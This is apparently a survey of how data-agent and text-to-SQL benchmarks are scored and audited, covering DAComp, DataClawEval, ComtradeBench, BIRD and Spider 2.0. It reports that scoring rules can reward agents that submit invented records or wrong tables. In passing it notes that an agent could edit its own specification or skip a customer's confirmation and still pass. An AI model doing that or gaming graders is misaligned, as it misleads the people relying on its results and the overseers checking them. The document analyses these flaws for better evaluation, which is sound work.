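The usual remedy is to give each run its own copy of everything. A container is an isolated environment that a program can create from a fixed image and then throw away. BIRD-INTERACT restarts a container with a fresh PostgreSQL database for every run. Agent-Diff fills a separate set of tables from a template each time, so several agents can run at once without affecting each other. Copying is easy for Spider 2.0's current dbt tasks because they use DuckDB, which stores a database as a file that a script can copy. ELT-Bench keeps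 four of its five kinds of source in containers, but its warehouse is a cloud service that someone has to clean up between runs.

A copy can differ from the real system. Slack and Google Calendar don't release their internal code, so Pysklo and colleagues used public documentation to rebuild the parts of the services that their tasks need. They sent the same requests to the copies and the real services and compared the responses. The copies leave out effects such as notifications, which don't matter for these tasks but would matter in a real workplace, where an agent could send a colleague many of them by mistake.

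## Should partly correct or open-ended work earn points, and who awards them?

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't show how close an agent came to a working result, but partial credit can give a high score to an unusable pipeline. In DAComp, an agent that builds a pipeline from scratch has to produce about 37 tables on average. If it got each table right 98% of the time, independently, it would complete fewer than half of the pipelines without a mistake (0.98³⁷ is about 47%). At 70% per table, it would complete almost none, so its all-or-nothing score would be nearly the same as that of an agent that gets every table wrong.

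The choice of scoring rule can greatly change a score. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gathered the results of 745 agents on 30 benchmarks and rescored stored runs under different rules. They found that the success rate can be close to zero when a run must pass every check, even if many individual checks pass. A reader who compares scores from two benchmarks may therefore mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in difficulty.

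When a task counts as complete only if every check passes, the number of checks strongly affects the score. HarveyAI-Lab, a legal benchmark in the collection, has about 60 checks per task and requires an agent to pass all of them. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would complete only about 0.2% of such tasks.

Partial credit measures the share of parts that are right but ignores how the parts depend on each other. A mistake in the first table of a pipeline can make every table built on it wrong, even if the SQL for the later tables is correct.

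### Three scores for one pipeline

DAComp measures this dependence directly. For the tasks that start from an empty repository, Lei and colleagues took existing projects for business software such as Salesforce, filled their schemas with synthetic data, and wrote a specification of every table, which the agent receives. The tasks on existing repositories, called evolution tasks, start from a new business request, such as adding the cost of winning each sale to the sales reports.

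The tables form three layers. Staging tables clean the raw data, intermediate tables join it and apply business rules, and marts are the finished tables that analysts use. A script compares each table with its gold version and produces three scores:

- The component score tests each table separately. The script runs the agent's SQL for that table on correct inputs, so mistakes elsewhere in the pipeline have no effect.
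- The cascading failure score tests the pipeline as the agent built it. A table scores zero if it is wrong or if any table upstream of it has scored zero.
- Strict success is 1 if every table is right and 0 otherwise.

In symbols, the cascading score of table j is:

`s_j = m_j × (product of s_k for every table k upstream of j)`

Here m_j is 1 if table j matches its gold version and 0 if it doesn't. The pipeline's score is the weighted average of s_j over all its tables. The component score is also a weighted average, first within each layer and then across the layers.

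Leaving layers aside, suppose a pipeline has five equally weighted tables. Tables A and B come from raw data, C uses A and B, D uses B, and E uses C and D. If only the SQL for A is wrong, the other four tables pass when tested on correct inputs, so the component score is 0.8. In the real pipeline, A's mistake also reaches C and then E. Only B and D are correct, so the cascading score is 0.4 and strict success is 0.

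The result depends on where the mistake is:

| Only faulty SQL | Component score | Tables that survive | Cascading score | Strict success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | B, D | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | A | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | A, B, D | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 |
| E | 0.8 | A, B, C, D | 0.8 | 0 |

The component score is the same in every row because it measures only how much correct SQL the agent wrote. The cascading score reflects how much damage the agent's mistake did to the pipeline. However, E fails in every row, so if E is the report that a manager reads, none of these pipelines is useful to the manager. A pipeline can get a cascading score of 0.8 even when its one important table is wrong. The formula allows different weights, so a task designer could put most of the points on the final tables.

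In one pattern of failure that Lei and colleagues describe, a staging table lists the same advertising account twice as "current". The next table joins accounts to their spending, so it counts that account's 10,000 as 20,000. The final table then reports a company total of 35,000 instead of 25,000. If only the staging SQL is at fault, two of the three tables pass the component test, but all three fail the cascading one.

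The cascading score can also be too harsh. If A has an error in a column that C doesn't use, C is correct but still scores zero.

The output doesn't have to match the gold tables exactly, because the script checks only key columns, leaves out columns that contain times, and rounds numbers to two decimal places. Rounding suits amounts of money better than percentages stored as fractions, because 14.6% and 15.4% both become 0.15 and count as equal.

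These are some of the 2025 results on the 30 tasks that start from an empty repository:

| Model | Component score | Cascading failure score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 27.7 |
| o3 | 35.6 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 20.2 | 2.4 |

GPT-5 lost half its score when it had to use its own upstream tables, so the component score overstates how useful it was for building a whole pipeline. Lei and colleagues traced about three times as many of GPT-5's calculation errors to wrong inputs as to the table's own SQL. All seven models they tested ranked in the same order on both scores.

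On the 50 evolution tasks, GPT-5 had a cascading score of 38.8 and a success rate of 20%. The success rate is lenient because a task counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. According to the paper's appendix, an attempt at an evolution task also succeeds if its cascading score is at least 80 out of 100, even if some tables are wrong. By that rule, the example pipeline with a faulty E would be a success.

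(All these models are from 2025. The leaderboard that Lei and colleagues publish on the project's website also has GPT-5 at the top, with the same figures.)

A benchmark can publish both a strict score and a partial one instead of choosing between them. *ClawForge* (2026), a test of command-line agents, computes both from the same checks. The strict score is the share of tasks on which every required check passed, and the partial score is a weighted average of the checks. An agent with a low strict score and a high partial score often comes close to completing tasks, whereas one that scores low on both tends to fail early.

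### Should an agent earn points for working carefully?

DataClawEval gives partial credit for the way an agent works as well as for what it produces. Meng and colleagues calculate the score for a task as:

`score = α × artifact score + (1 − α) × process score`

The artifact is the code and output table that the agent delivers. For most tasks α is 0.7, so the artifact is worth 70 points and the process 30, but some tasks use 0.6 or 0.5. A script written for each task awards all the points. In the five tasks that Meng and colleagues describe in detail, it divides the process score as follows:

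- 35% for exploration, such as looking at schemas and sample rows before writing code
- 40% for efficiency, meaning few failed attempts and little repeated work
- 25% for checking the output afterwards, for example by counting its rows

Meng and colleagues argue that experienced engineers do these things routinely and that a test of the output alone cannot detect them. The argument is reasonable because there is no gold table at work, so an agent's own checks may be the only protection against a silent failure. An output can also be correct by luck, as with the shop query that left out the country and still returned the right two rows. Some misconduct doesn't show in the output either, since an agent can edit its own specification or skip a customer's confirmation and still produce the right tables.

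But DataClawEval's process score doesn't measure misconduct of that kind, and it rewards habits that should already improve the output. The agent that invented its own revenue categories would have got more of the table right if it had read one more file. Extra points for reading that file would reward it twice for the same good habit. Among the 16 agents that Meng and colleagues tested, the number of tool calls had almost no relation to the score.

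A script can also detect that an agent ran a check more easily than it can judge whether the check was any good. The same agent looked at five rows of its finished table and saw nothing wrong, which might well earn it points for checking. Once developers know the scoring rules, they can train an agent to count rows at the end of every task, whether or not it uses the count.

An agent can apparently earn a lot of process points even when its output is wrong. One DataClawEval task asks for a forecast of how many copies of a service a company will need. Its artifact score gives 15 points for a program that runs, 15 for the right schema, 20 for the right rows, 40 for the right numbers and 10 for the right labels. An agent whose program runs and writes a table with the right columns, but gets every row, number and label wrong, would earn 30% of the artifact score, which is worth 21 points. A perfect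 process score would add 30, for a total of 51 out of 100. In a task on suspicious friend requests, where α is 0.5, the same calculation gives 67.5 points for a table with no correct figures.

These are extreme cases, and Meng and colleagues may have safeguards in the scripts that the paper doesn't describe. They give zero to any run that reaches the time limit without an output, however careful the work was. But finished runs with wrong outputs are common. Of the 292 runs that scored below 50, 102 ended without any error but wrote a wrong table.

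Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own test, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* and showed that points for good habits can be seriously misleading. In the test, an agent fetches pages of trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and subtotals, and submits the rest with a log of its work. A fixed program graded each submission out of 100. It scored "correctness" by comparing the number of submitted lines with the number the agent itself had declared, and "robustness" by looking for retries in the log.

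Zhang and colleagues gave the program some prepared submissions:

| Submission | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Correct records, tidy report | 0.987 |
| Invented records, tidy report | 0.987 |
| No records, tidy report | 0.648 |

An agent that submitted correct records lost 0.398 if its report contradicted them, so it scored lower than an agent that made everything up. The scoring program gave the same result every time, but it never compared the records with the true ones.

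The repaired version makes that comparison with an F1 score, which combines the share of submitted records that are right with the share of true records that the agent found. Eight models that had been indistinguishable then scored from 0.000 to 0.974. These differences appeared only after Zhang and colleagues also made the models handle retries and remove duplicates, which the original harness had done for every model.

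Another way to keep effort from making up for a wrong result is to cap the score. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, a judge scores several aspects of a run, but the score for the deliverable limits the total. A deliverable that fails any required condition gets at most 0.40. With this cap, the agent with the wrong forecast would get at most 40 points instead of 51. An agent that produces no deliverable can still get some credit if the record of the run shows that it did part of the work.

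Measuring how an agent works is useful, but adding that measure to the score for its output makes the total hard to interpret. A score of 70 could mean a perfect table produced carelessly or a flawed table produced carefully, and a company would treat the two very differently. Reporting separate scores for process and output would remove this ambiguity.

### Reports with more than one right answer

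DAComp has no gold table for the written reports that answer its business questions. One question is how well a retailer does in four regions and three market segments, and where it should expand. The term "penetration rate" in that question could mean a share of sales or orders, and there are several sensible ways to measure profitability.

Lei and colleagues grade these reports with rubrics, lists of specific points a report should cover. Experts split each question into requirements and then into smaller steps, and list the acceptable methods, or "paths", for each step. An average question has about 6 steps, 13 paths and 22 items to score. A language model finds the path that best matches the report and applies only the items for that path.

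For example, a report that measures penetration by sales can earn four points:

- one for defining the rate and calculating it for each year
- two for numbers that match the experts' results, such as an average of about 29.72% for consumers in the West
- one for drawing at least three valid conclusions

A report that counts orders is scored on different items. This solves a problem that Spider 2.0's column checks could not solve well, because the agent can choose one reasonable reading of the task and defend it without covering every reading at once.

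The experts calculate the reference numbers with code before they write the rubric. When several calculations are acceptable, the rubric gives the steps instead of a number. For the most open questions, the judge decides whether the method suits the problem, whether the agent carried it out properly and whether the conclusions follow. Lei and colleagues looked at reports from five language models and found no strategy that their paths had missed. Newer models may well come up with strategies outside those paths, in which case the score depends much more on the judge's own knowledge.

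The rubric covers completeness, accuracy and insight. For readability, depth and charts, the judge compares the report with five baseline reports, which Lei and colleagues put together from the outputs of several language models. If G, S and B are the numbers of comparisons in which the new report is better, the same or worse, then:

`comparison score = max(0, G − B) / (G + S + B)`

A report that beats three baselines, ties with one and loses to one gets (3 − 1) / 5, or 0.4. A report that beats two and loses to three gets 0, the same as a report that loses to all five. The rubric counts for 60% of the final score and the comparison with the baselines for 40%.

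A report can therefore score well on presentation and badly on facts. GPT-5, the best model in 2025, got 76.8 for depth but only 43.8 for accuracy, and 50.8 overall. Accuracy items carry 66% of the rubric's weight and completeness items 14%. A report with no correct numbers, and therefore no valid conclusions, could in principle get about 8 points for completeness and 40 from the comparisons, for a total of 48, nearly as many as GPT-5. A judge would probably notice such a bad report, but the published comparison instructions don't include the correct numbers.

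The rubric itself can also allow flawed work to earn most of the points. In one case, an agent comparing sales channels calculated the average unit price by averaging the listed prices, when it should have weighted them by revenue. This made its report's conclusions about which channels were profitable misleading. The agent still got 5 of the 6 points for that step because the sales volumes and revenues were right.

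### How closely the judge agrees with experts

To test the judge, Lei and colleagues had experts grade 300 reports by eight language models, with more than 7,000 rubric items in total. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for the agreement that chance would produce and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash:

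| What they graded | Agreement between experts | Agreement between judge and experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric items | 0.906 | 0.834 |
| Comparisons of depth | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Comparisons of charts | 0.753 | 0.735 |
| Comparisons of readability | 0.601 | 0.604 |

On rubric items, the judge agrees with experts a little less than the experts agree with each other. On the comparisons, it agrees with them about as well as another expert would. But experts often disagree about readability, so that part of the score is less reliable whether the judge or an expert awards it.

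The judge also ranked the eight models in the same order as the experts did. Three other judges ranked seven agents in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and a fourth, smaller judge changed the order slightly. The scores varied much more than the rankings. GPT-5's reports got 53.7 from one judge and 71.6 from another, so DAComp scores are comparable only if the same judge awarded them.

The experts and the judge worked from the same rubrics, so their agreement shows only that the judge applies a rubric much as a person would. If a reference number in the rubric is wrong, both will mark down a report that gives the correct one.

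### Judges that read code without running it

Meng and colleagues tested whether language models could replace their grading scripts, and the models graded much worse than the scripts did. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the outputs of one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, on all 100 DataClawEval tasks. They graded each output three times, using prompts with the same criteria and points as the scripts.

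| | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grading scripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 82.1 | 84.4 | 74.3 |
| MySQL tasks | 87.7 | 91.8 | 85.1 |
| HiveSQL tasks | 81.3 | 82.4 | 65.0 |
| FlinkSQL tasks | 74.9 | 72.9 | 67.0 |
| Average deviation between repeats of a task | 6.35 | 1.99 | 0 |

Both judges scored too high overall, by 8 and 10 points. On the tasks scored least consistently, the standard deviation of the three scores exceeded 55 points, so the same output could get nearly full marks one time and almost none the next.

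The averages hide some of the grading errors because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. This makes the average for FlinkSQL programs, whose results depend on when each record arrives, look more accurate than the individual grades. One of these programs got 92 points from the scripts and 17 from the judges, while two others got 17 from the scripts and 90 to 92 from the judges.

Meng and colleagues also write that the judges more than tripled the process score, from 22.2 to about 75, but this comparison seems to mix two scales. The scripts' product and process scores, 52.1 and 22.2, add up to the overall score of 74.3, so they are probably points out of roughly 70 and 30. The judges' scores appear to be out of 100. The overall scores don't have this problem, so they are more reliable for comparison.

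Some of the judges' errors would be easy to prevent. On an item worth 5 points, they awarded between 13 and 15 on average, and one line of code could have capped the score at 5. The study assumes the scripts are correct, so any mistake in a script counts against the judges. Meng and colleagues had, however, tested every script on a correct solution and a deliberately altered one. Since the outputs came from only one agent, the study can't show whether the judges would have ranked agents wrongly.

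Random variation explains less of the contrast with DAComp than it seems to. When Lei and colleagues repeated the grading of fixed reports eight times, a model's average score over many tasks varied by less than 0.35 points. Random errors mostly cancel in such an average, whereas Meng and colleagues give the variation for a single task. If the errors on different tasks are independent, variation of 0.2 or 0.3 points in an average over 50 to 100 tasks implies variation of about 1 to 3 points per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.99 is in that range.

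The bigger difference is that DAComp's judge compares a number in a report with one that an expert has already calculated, while DataClawEval's judges had to read a program and work out what it would produce on data they could not query. A judge with access to the database, or even just to the output table and the expected one, might have done much better, but most of its work would then be a comparison that a script can do with less compute and with the same result every time.

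### Where a judge is worth the risk

Programs can grade more kinds of work than they usually do. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scores 344 data-science tasks without a language model. Its scripts compare tables and text, give structured files fractional credit for the share of entries that are correct, and convert a predictive model's error into a score between 0 and 1. They also grade charts by comparing the plotted data and plot settings with a reference. DAComp uses a judge for charts, which makes sense when the agent chooses what to draw, but a task that specifies the chart doesn't need a judge.

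Sun and colleagues use a language model only to diagnose which skills an agent lacked. They treat the broad agreement between the resulting skill scores and the task scores as evidence for the method. But the model's input includes the task score, so some agreement is guaranteed.

A judge is easier to defend when a report has qualities that no script can test. One DAComp question concerns students who have had suicidal thoughts. An agent selected the right students and calculated every statistic correctly. But it repeated the numbers where the question asked for a profile of high-risk students, and it left out the required note on the limits and safe use of the analysis. A script that checked only the numbers would have given the report full marks. The judge's rubric had an item for each omission, and the judge could apply both just by reading the report.

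DAComp also uses a judge for some criteria that can't be checked by reading. In its planning tasks, the agent designs a pipeline without building it. One published rubric for such a design requires the pipeline to produce at least 200 valid profiles of sales representatives, and to show that representatives with better customers also get more repeat business. A written plan contains no output data, so the judge can only guess whether the pipeline would meet either condition unless someone builds and runs it.

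## How often are the reference answers wrong, and does it change the rankings?

Experts who audited BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow found annotation errors in more than half of the items they examined. An annotation error is a fault in the test item, such as a wrong gold query or a question with several valid readings. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) report errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development set. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they report errors in 76 of the 121 questions (62.8%) whose gold queries are public. They then corrected the faulty questions in a set of 100 from BIRD and retested 16 agents. Most scores rose, and the agents' ranking changed a lot.

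### How the audit worked

SAR-Agent, a language-model agent running OpenAI's o3, reviewed each item first. It received the question, the gold query, the schema and any hint, a short note that BIRD attaches to many questions to explain a term or formula. It then wrote small test queries, one at a time, to check parts of the gold query against the data. After at most 30 rounds, it wrote a report on whether the gold query was correct and the question clear.

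One BIRD question asks what percentage of game cards without a "power" value are in French. The gold query joins the table of cards to a table of translations and counts the resulting rows. SAR-Agent checked it as follows:

1. It counted the cards without power and got 31,053.
2. It joined them to the translations and got 128,569 rows, so the join was repeating cards.
3. It counted the cards that have a French translation and got 14,892.
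4. It ran the gold query, which returned 12.98%. The correct share is 14,892 / 31,053, or 47.96%.

Such a review cost $0.44 per item on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow.

Two of the four authors independently checked every item the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement. They ran their own queries and looked up facts in outside sources. They confirmed 228 of the 274 flagged BIRD items (83%) and 70 of the 79 Snow items (89%). They then searched the other questions on the same databases for similar mistakes.

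The BIRD total of 263 faulty items includes errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise, which found 161 (32.3%) in the same set. SAR-Agent found 138 of those. Of the 263, 228 came from the agent, 23 were found only by Arcwise, and 12 came from the search for similar mistakes.

Nobody fully reviewed the items the agent had passed, so the true rate could be higher. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReViSQL*, used the same agent on 2,500 items from BIRD's training set and had experts check all of them. When the agent reported an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the faults that the experts found. The experts judged 61.1% of the items faulty under a strict standard that required a question to specify its output format and have a non-empty answer.

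### Four types of error

Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. An item can have more than one type, so the counts for the four types add up to more than 263 and 76.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The query doesn't match the question | The question excludes the limits of a range, but `BETWEEN` includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | The query counts a card once for each translation | 152 | 44 |
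| The query or the hint gets the subject wrong | The query leaves out racing drivers with the status "+1 Lap", who did finish the race | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | Two tables have a column that could hold the "doctor's diagnosis" | 78 | 18 |

An error of the first type occurs in a Snow question that asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. The gold query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but Snowflake's function takes the longitude first. The query therefore searches around a point in north-western Ukraine instead of one in the Persian Gulf. An agent that puts the two numbers in the right order gets a different result and fails.

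The third type includes a BIRD question about which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. Its hint equates these grades with "K-12", and the gold query ranks the schools by K-12 enrolment. In American usage, K-12 includes kindergarten, so the ranking counts pupils whom the question leaves out, but an agent that follows the hint still passes.

Another wrong hint, in BIRD's training set, defines "at least 10 movies" as more than 10, and the same mistake in ELT-Bench probably comes from that hint.

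Some ambiguities make a question almost impossible to pass. The gold queries for seven Snow questions remove quotation marks from the results, although the questions don't ask for this. An agent that leaves the marks in place fails all seven.

### Why careful review missed so much

Both benchmarks had gone through several rounds of checking. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. For Spider 2.0, reviewers found errors in 45% of the items in the first round and 5% in the second, and Lei and colleagues corrected them. The 5% includes only errors that the second reviewers noticed, so it doesn't estimate how many remained.

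The most common type of error is hard to notice by reading. The query about French cards runs without an error message and returns 12.98%, which looks as plausible as 47.96%. Agents also make this kind of silent error, and a reviewer can catch it only by testing the intermediate steps on the data.

Reviewers can also share the annotators' wrong assumptions. BIRD's documentation for a database of Californian schools marks the `rtype` column as "unuseful", but this column separates schools from school districts. The gold queries for at least five questions about schools ignore it. A reviewer who trusted the documentation would have approved those queries.

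Spider 2.0's annotators wrote each question from a query they already had. Someone who knows what a query is supposed to do may well miss that it does something else. BIRD's questions also span 37 fields, and few reviewers know both how Formula 1 classifies its drivers and how American schools count their grades.

Part of the gap comes from the auditors' stricter standard, but that doesn't explain the swapped coordinates or the repeated cards.

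Rewording the questions helped little. In July 2025 Lei and colleagues reworded many of the Snow questions to remove ambiguity, including 71 of the 121 that Jin and colleagues audited. Faulty items fell only from 80 to 76, and the changes introduced new errors in six. One question asked for the percentage of motorcycle deaths that involved riders with and without helmets. Under the new wording, the solver must divide deaths by collisions. A collision can kill two people, so the result could exceed 100%.

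### Sixteen agents on corrected questions

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random items from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and found faults in 48. They corrected the gold query in 41 items, the question in 19 and the hint in 17, and many needed more than one change.

For six items they also changed the data, because a wrong query would have passed by luck. One asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so sorting them puts an 11-minute lap before a 2-minute one, because 1 comes before 2. No lap in the data was long enough to expose this mistake, so they added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap.

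They then ran all 16 open-source agents from BIRD's leaderboard that they could reproduce. Most use GPT-4o or smaller open models, so the scores themselves are out of date. The table shows half the agents, with ranks in brackets. The last column gives the results after people corrected only the gold queries and left the questions and hints unchanged.

| Agent | Original | Everything corrected | Only gold queries corrected |
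| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1st) | 71 (7th) | 69 (13th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2nd) | 69 (11th) | 71 (7th) |
| GSR | 66 (4th) | 68 (13th) | 75 (3rd) |
| Alpha-SQL | 65 (5th) | 78 (3rd) | 76 (2nd) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6th) | 81 (1st) | 75 (3rd) |
| CHESS | 62 (7th) | 81 (1st) | 80 (1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14th) | 75 (5th) | 70 (10th) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 (15th) | 52 (16th) | 58 (15th) |

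After all the corrections, 12 agents scored higher and four scored lower. The changes ranged from −7% to +31% of an agent's original score, or −4 to +19 points. CHESS, which tests its candidate queries before choosing one, gained the most and rose from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL rose nine places, and GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine, which were the largest changes in rank.

Jin and colleagues compared the orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

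`r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))`

Here d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. The value of r is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences between each agent's ranks on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions add up to 461 when tied agents share their average rank. So r is 1 − 2,766 / 4,080, or 0.32.

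A low correlation could mean that 100 questions are too few to rank the agents reliably. To check this, Jin and colleagues compared the agents' ranking on the 100 original questions with their ranking on the full development set. That correlation was 0.85, so the sample reproduces the full-set ranking well, and most of the changes in ranking probably come from the corrections.

### How much of this holds up?

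The individual ranks are unreliable. The 95% margin of error for a score is:

`margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)`

An accuracy of 70% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. After the corrections, eight of the 16 agents scored between 68 and 71. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose by two points, and three more correct answers would have put it in a tie for seventh. The correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise, because with only 16 agents the data are consistent with values from slightly below zero to about 0.7.

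CHESS's improvement is more solid. After the corrections, 26 of its answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. (That would be a gain of 22 points, not 19. The agents had to run again on the corrected questions, and CHESS may have answered some unchanged questions differently the second time.)

At least 185 of the 498 BIRD items (37%) and 58 of the 121 Snow items (48%) are faulty even if we exclude every item with any ambiguity. A reader might not count ambiguity as an error, since real users often ask ambiguous questions. In the last column of the table, which leaves the ambiguous questions unchanged, CHESS is still first, Contextual-SQL falls even further, and the correlation with the original order, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.4. But GSR comes third and MAC-SQL tenth, so their nine-place moves depended on the rewritten questions.

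A faulty item doesn't always lead to a wrong grade. Contextual-SQL got 73 of the original questions right although only 52 had no fault, so it matched the gold result on at least 21 faulty ones. BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists a score of 92.96% for data engineers and database students. They could hardly have scored that high if half the gold queries returned a wrong result, unless they shared the annotators' assumptions or took a much cleaner set of questions. Zhu and colleagues report that a version of Mini-Dev that keeps the original questions and hints corrects only 80 of the 498 gold queries (16.1%). So 52.8% of items have some fault, but a much smaller share have a gold query that contradicts its own question and hint.

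The evidence on Spider 2.0-Snow is weaker. The 121 audited questions are the ones with public gold queries rather than a random sample of the 547, so the error rate among the other 426 could be higher or lower. Jin and colleagues used the gold queries as they stood in August 2025 and note that the maintainers updated them on 29 October. They also didn't re-score any agents on corrected Snow questions, so all their evidence about rankings comes from BIRD. If the error rate they found still applied to all 547 questions, a system that scores 90% would have to reproduce many faulty answers.

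Even so, the audit leaves little doubt that both benchmarks had many wrong gold queries in 2025. It also shows that a lead of a few points on BIRD's original leaderboard is almost no evidence that the leading agent is better.

### How an agent learns the mistakes in its reference

A wrong gold query lowers the score of an agent that answers correctly and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake. The clearest example in BIRD is a missing `DISTINCT`. A query that counts the students taking a three-credit course needs `DISTINCT` so that it counts each student once, even if some take two such courses. Many of BIRD's gold queries leave it out and count such students twice.

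For 12 of the 100 questions, correcting only the gold query changed the mark for CHESS's answer from wrong to right. In five of those, the annotators had omitted `DISTINCT`. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter version of the audit, Jin and colleagues found four questions where OpenSearch-SQL was marked correct because it had left out `DISTINCT`, as the gold query had.

Agents can pick up such habits from BIRD's training set, which has similar errors. OpenSearch-SQL puts examples from the training set in its prompt, and Contextual-SQL chooses among its queries with a model trained on the whole set. The other two agents whose scores fell, DTS-SQL and SFT CodeS-15B, are fine-tuned models. CHESS uses neither examples nor fine-tuning. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since two other agents with fine-tuned models, OmniSQL and CSC-SQL, gained 9 and 7 points.

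Zhu and colleagues tested the idea directly with reinforcement learning. A model writes several queries for each question and receives a reward of 1 for each query whose result matches the gold query's result, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the rewarded kinds of query more likely. When the gold query lacks a necessary `DISTINCT`, a correct query gets 0 and a query that also omits it gets 1.

Zhu and colleagues trained one model on about 9,000 original BIRD items and another on their corrected set of 2,462. Rewards rose for both models, but on corrected test questions the first got worse as training continued while the second steadily improved. The second model finished 8.2 and 9.0 points ahead on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, with about a quarter of the training data. They attribute 23% of the failures in testing to the habit of leaving out `DISTINCT`.

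The same research group corrected the training questions and much of the test, so some of this advantage may come from shared conventions. But the second model also led by 13.9 points on Spider 2.0-Snow, which the group had not corrected, so shared conventions can't explain all of it.

Developers can also stop training at the wrong point if they rely on faulty items to decide. When Zhu and colleagues used the original BIRD questions to choose the best checkpoint, they picked step 30, which scored 77.3% on the corrected test. When they used corrected questions, they picked step 290, which scored 85.9%.

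Even from a corrected reference answer, a model can learn habits that don't suit every question. One corrected training item uses SQL's `LIKE` to find a value anywhere within a text. A test question about black cards requires an exact match, to exclude cards with several colours. The trained model used `LIKE` in 93.8% of its attempts at that question and got it wrong.

### Corrections from the maintainers and others

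BIRD's maintainers have corrected their development set at least twice. After a cleaning in September 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%. The maintainers released a more thorough revision on 6 November 2025, before Jin and colleagues published the full audit. According to the release notes, five PhD researchers led a review of every item, with help from engineers and master's students. The maintainers also thank Arcwise and other users there for reporting problems.

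The team calls ambiguity "an inherent feature of natural language" and doesn't accept that a benchmark should remove all of it. It plans to add a setting like BIRD-INTERACT, in which a model can get clarification from the user. That would be a fair way to test ambiguous questions. Until then, an agent still loses the point if it chooses a reasonable reading that differs from the annotator's.

The release notes don't include the number of items changed. On BIRD's new version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.97% and GPT-5.1 scored 64.02%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, two agents running GPT-5.2 scored between 82% and 88% on corrected versions of Mini-Dev. The models, methods and questions all differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that faults remain in the new version.

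Lei and colleagues describe the October 2025 update to Spider 2.0 as a repair of the evaluation suite but don't list which reference answers changed. Emergence AI has published its own corrected version, Spider2-E. The company examined 32 questions on which its results didn't match the reference. It attributed 28 of the mismatches to the benchmark, including 20 to changes in live data, and the other four to errors in its system's queries. Emergence AI had a reason to blame the benchmark because it was judging its own system, but it published the cause it assigned to each question.

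Other groups have made their own corrections too:

| Corrected set | Based on | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL | BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 items | 80 gold queries |
| Arcwise-Plat-Full | BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 items | 132 gold queries, 88 questions, 97 hints |
| BIRD-clear | BIRD development set, 1,534 items | 412 items |
| BIRD-Verified | 2,500 BIRD training items | Faults corrected in most items, 1.5% discarded |
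| BIRD's release of November 2025 | BIRD development set | No count published |
| Spider2-E | Spider 2.0-Snow, 547 items | 23 items removed, some gold queries replaced |

BIRD-clear comes from *MCI-SQL* (2026), which describes BIRD's own revision as unreleased, although it had come out four months earlier. BIRD-clear's 412 items are 27% of the development set, about half the error rate that Jin and colleagues found in Mini-Dev. Newer checks keep finding faults. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) describes faulty gold queries that earlier audits missed, including one that returns a card's ID instead of its name. *SALUS* (2026) lists 166 errors in another sample of BIRD, of which 134 are wrong gold queries and only 14 are ambiguous questions.

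The people who correct BIRD don't always agree on what makes a query correct. When a question asks for the cheapest car, Zhu and colleagues remove `LIMIT 1` from the gold query, because several cars may share the lowest price. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes another correction of the development set, which adds missing `LIMIT` clauses so that each query always returns the same result. An agent that lists all the tied cars could therefore pass on one corrected version of BIRD and fail on another.

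## How can a faulty test be found and repaired?

The most detailed example of a repaired data-agent test is ELT-Bench, in which agents load data into a warehouse and then build tables from it. In March 2026, auditors released a corrected version, ELT-Bench-Verified. They investigated every column that one agent had apparently got wrong and found that the test was at fault in about a third of the cases. After the repairs, the agent's score rose from 46 to 66 correct data models out of 203.

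### A newer model, then a repaired test

ELT-Bench's early scores were low partly because the models were older and partly because the test was faulty. To measure the two effects separately, the auditors first replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the same harness, SWE-Agent. Then they kept the new model and repaired the test. They also ran a simpler harness, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

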